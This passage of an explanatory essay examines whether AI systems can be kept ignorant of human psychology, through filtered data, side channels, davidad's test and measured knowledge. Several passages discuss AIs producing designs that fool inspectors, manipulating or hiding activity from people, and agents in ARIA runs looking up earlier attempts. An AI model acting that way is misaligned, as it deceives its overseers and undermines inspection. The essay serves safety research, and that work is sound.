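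Suppose, for example, that two AIs each find a good design half the time, and that 4% of all bad designs look good. When the AI with a human model fails, it offers one of the bad designs that look good. All its designs then pass inspection, and the chance that any of them is good stays at 50%. The AI without a human model picks its bad designs at random, so inspectors catch 96% of them. The chance that a design is good, once it has passed, is

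0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 96%.

Inspection can still select for designs that fool the inspectors. If developers reject every version of the AI whose flaws they notice, they may end up with one whose flaws they missed. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure from training on human approval, because it acts less often.

They also argue that an AI with a good psychological model of people would find it much easier to manipulate them or hide its activity from them. Programming errors would matter more too. If a mistake reversed an AI's goal, for instance, they would rather the goal be about puzzles than about what people want. Detailed models of people might even be conscious and capable of suffering.

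Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider these arguments decisive. It isn't obvious how to put an AI without human models to good use, since people couldn't rely on it to understand what they meant and would have to specify every task precisely.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version called STEM AI. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger thought it could bring large benefits in areas like protein folding, but it couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people. The technology it produced might also make dangerous AI easier to build.

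By 2021, Garrabrant put more weight on a different reason, that a ban on all thoughts about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulating them. He thought researchers might learn to tell an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but was much less hopeful that they could tell an AI that understands people from one that is manipulating them.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted the approach would work, mainly because learning to reason from scratch is much harder than learning it from people. He also argued that how much an AI models people is a matter of degree and depends mostly on its task, with physics requiring little such modelling and marketing a lot. Garrabrant persuaded him that human feedback on an AI's reasoning gives it more information about people than feedback on its results does. Developers who want an AI to stay ignorant of people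 may therefore have to give up some oversight.

### The argument from side channels

Garrabrant had hoped that people could train an AI by following a fixed procedure, so that little of their own psychology would get into the data. A listener objected that there would be side channels even if the people were only solving equations. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but thought an AI might do something very useful before it mattered. Spelled out, the objection is:

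1. Data that people produce carry traces of those people.
2. Designers can't list every trace.
3. A capable enough learner will use the traces.
4. Restricting the data to other subjects therefore can't guarantee that the learner stays ignorant of people.

Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is only that restricting what an AI sees can't guarantee that it stays ignorant of people. The restriction might still leave it knowing very little about them.

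### Do scientific data carry traces of people?

Most scientific data contain clues about people. Base ten probably comes from our ten fingers, and the second began as a fraction of the Earth's day. The lumen, the unit of brightness printed on light bulb boxes, depends on the sensitivity of the human eye. One watt of green light at 555 nanometres is 683 lumens, but one watt of red light at 650 nanometres is only about 73, and one of blue light at 450 nanometres about 26. From a table of lamps with their spectra, power and lumens, an AI could work out how sensitive the human eye is to each colour.

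The choice of problems also reveals information about people. Textbook exercises often have round answers because students work them out by hand, and databases of protein structures contain a disproportionate number of human proteins. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them.

In *Side-channels: input versus output* (2022), the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argues that developers can keep an AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, provided that two conditions hold. The training data must be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms followed different laws, and the training process must get no other information from the computer it runs on. If D is the data and h a hypothesis about human psychology, this means that P(D | h) is the same for every h. By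 Bayes' rule, training then leaves the probability of each hypothesis unchanged, however capable the learner is.

His best example is an AI that learns Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go are a human invention, so they probably don't pass his test perfectly. But the data processing inequality implies that a billion games of self-play can't reveal more about people than the rules and the program that generated the games.

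A simulator of Newtonian physics with randomly shaped objects would be more useful to engineers and a little riskier. Its settings could reveal something about people, for example if gravity always had Earth's strength or every object were a convenient size for a human hand.

These examples show that designers can avoid most traces by generating the data instead of collecting them. But generated data leave out much of what an engineer needs to know. To design a faster processor, an AI would need to know how existing factories work, what tools they have and what customers want. None of this would be the same in the octopuses' universe. davidad accepts that the trade-off is real, and doesn't expect AI companies to take this care by default. The large collections of web text they use don't pass his test.

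### Can designers find every trace?

Later discoveries have mostly supported Lampson's doubt that anyone could list every channel in a system. Researchers have less experience with traces in training data, but the X-ray experiments are discouraging because Gichoya and colleagues never found out which features revealed a patient's race.

Readers of davidad's post argued about whether even the way computers store numbers reveals something about the people who built them. One reader pointed out that engineers made many small decisions, such as how many digits to keep and how to handle numbers very close to zero, and that each reveals a few bits of information. davidad replied that some of these choices are natural. He expected at least 10% of alien computers to have the special format for tiny numbers. If so, seeing that format reveals at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits about who built the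 computer. The reader answered that the bits add up, though nobody knows how many an AI would need.

Designers don't need a complete list of traces if everything the AI receives is short. If the rules of a game and the program that generates its training data fit into 10,000 bits, all the traces in them, including ones nobody has thought of, amount to at most 10,000 bits. For a gigabyte of scientific papers, the limit is 8 billion bits, which is far too high to be reassuring.

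### Will a learner use the traces?

Even a tiny improvement in a network's predictions adds up over a large training set. A pattern that saves a thousandth of a bit per word saves 10 million bits over 10 billion words. A learner looking for the shortest complete description of its data would therefore adopt the pattern if describing it took fewer than 10 million bits. Real networks only approximate this and can miss patterns, but larger training sets make fainter patterns worth learning.

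Some evidence suggests that capable systems take whatever information they can get. The UK research agency ARIA (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs where old logs or shared folders were visible, the agents sometimes tried to look up previous attempts instead of working out the rules. But they had been told to find those rules, and earlier attempts were an obvious place to look. A network trained to predict physics data has no comparable task that would lead it to search for facts about people.

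A network can also use a trace without representing where it comes from. It might learn that the answers to exercises are usually round numbers without having a concept of students. It might reconstruct the eye's sensitivity to colour from the table of lamps and treat it as one more property of light. GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 only because it had already been trained on text about Paris. A network trained on no text about people would have to form the concept of a person before it could connect these patterns.

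This makes the third premise doubtful when applied to human psychology. A learner will probably use many of the traces, but it may do so without learning anything that would help it deceive someone.

### How far can inference go?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that a sufficiently intelligent learner could get much further than this. The humans in the story, who are much cleverer than we are, stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for the people who built it. Stars begin to brighten and dim one at a time, once a second, in a pattern that forms a binary message. The message stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. The humans work out that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and the humans use them to develop a good theory of how the objects move.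 Millennia later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word "rock", and Earth's psychologists start to work out how the creatures think.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He agrees that there is a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But the limit is extremely high, because half a megabyte could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴.

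A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the webcam wouldn't record the necessary information. Each new frame mostly repeats earlier ones, so the AI learns less and less after the first few. The effects that would reveal the law of gravity are also much too small to see. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass.)

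The video would also fit many other theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. titotal adds that the pictures of an apple and of grass in the reply were both generated by software that included neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. Physicists found the right laws by building equipment to isolate one effect at a time.

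Yudkowsky says only that the AI would consider general relativity, while titotal mostly argues that it couldn't have good grounds for believing it. titotal seems right, and an AI would usually need such grounds to use a theory. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) also uses general relativity as an example of a discovery made with few observations, and argues that language models lack a way to generate new explanations like Einstein's. Relying on this weakness for safety would be risky, since later systems may not have it.

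The story gives even less support to the idea that an AI could learn psychology from physics data. Its humans already know about evolution and psychology from their own world, and they begin to understand the aliens' minds only after the aliens appear in the pictures. An early reader of the story commented that a video of a falling rock seemed equally likely to come from any number of alien species. This is essentially the test that davidad later proposed. A colour camera would reveal a little more, because it records three colours to suit human eyes, but creatures with such eyes could have many kinds of mind.

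### Attackers and learners compared

Side-channel attackers have advantages that a network in training lacks. They know what they are looking for and usually know how the machine works. They can often check their answer, for example by testing a candidate private key against the public one. A network trained on physics has no way to check a theory about what makes people gullible.

Attackers can also keep taking new measurements, and they often choose the inputs, as Brumley and Boneh did. A training set is fixed, so training on it again adds no information. A thousand exercises by the same author mostly repeat the same habits, like the later frames of titotal's video.

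Human psychology is also a different kind of target from an AES key. The key is short, and an attacker can find it one byte at a time. Human psychology has no such short description and doesn't divide into small pieces that a learner could test one by one.

In other ways, the comparison with side channels understates the problem. Kocher and colleagues had to extract their smartcard's signal from much stronger noise, but a column of figures in lumens has almost no noise. An AI could see the units, notation, choice of problems and design of instruments directly. Neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor davidad estimates how much these signals reveal about people, so the size of the leak is an open question.

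A learner also doesn't need an exact answer. An AES key with one wrong bit is useless, whereas a rough idea of how people behave could help an AI deceive them. Even if training only narrowed the possibilities, the AI would need less evidence from its users to learn the rest, just as preparation lets a profiled attack succeed with fewer measurements from the target.

### Training with fewer traces

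Developers who want an AI without human models should measure what it knows instead of inferring this from a list of what they removed. They can begin with the data. Suppose they mix equal numbers of human-written and computer-generated problems and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it is right 90% of the time, each problem carries at least

1 − H₂(0.1) = 0.53 bits

about its origin, where H₂ is the uncertainty function from the limit on side-channel attacks. This would show that human authorship leaves a mark, though not that the mark reveals anything about psychology.

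Testing the AI itself is harder. Even if it scores exactly at chance on 1,000 four-option questions, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a small advantage. Such an advantage can matter when it adds up, as it did in Poudel and Rahimi's attack on AES.

A more serious objection is that a test can reveal only the knowledge it was designed to detect. An AI trained on equations might fail every question about people because it can't read English. Developers could get around this by giving it a little training on human behaviour and measuring how quickly it learns. For comparison, they would need a similar AI trained only on computer-generated problems, since any well-trained network may learn new subjects faster than an untrained one. But they would still have to choose which behaviour to test, and could overlook something important, as the evaluators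 of Infineon's library did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experimental results may not carry over to real use.

It therefore makes more sense to ask how much an AI knows about people than whether it knows anything. Developers could measure how much better it predicts people's choices than a simple rule such as always guessing the most common choice. They could then set a limit based on the AI's job. An AI that proves theorems could have a much stricter limit than one that designs hospitals.

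Using less data should help in addition to filtering it, because a smaller dataset contains fewer of the traces that the filter's designers missed. Where possible, developers could generate problems by computer, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest for virtual training environments. They could also rename variables and multiply the units in each problem by random factors, much as blinding randomises a message before decryption. This would hide the absolute size of the metre or the second, but not the ratios between quantities in the same problem.

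Developers should avoid using a general language model to write the problems, because subliminal learning could pass on some of its traits. They would also need to limit what the AI learns in use, because a filtered model can still use anything in its prompt, and a long conversation with a user contains plenty of information about people.

Even a well-tested AI of this kind would need other safeguards. Suppose ignorance fails 10% of the time and human inspection also fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But Kumar and Garrabrant's own argument gives reason to think they aren't independent, because an AI that has learned about people is better at getting past inspectors. If inspection fails half the time once ignorance has failed, both fail 5% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers whether safety methods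 in general fail independently or together.

Some researchers have stopped trying to keep AI ignorant of people. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI, a proposed system that would learn from human writing but treat it as evidence about the people who wrote it. Before training, developers would label each claim, request or attempt at persuasion with its source and context. The system would learn to predict the results of actions, but training would never reward it for bringing those results about. The paper suggests that current models misbehave partly because they imitate human drives in their training text. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this while still knowing a great deal about people. If its training failed to keep it from pursuing its own goals, it would already have the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to withhold.
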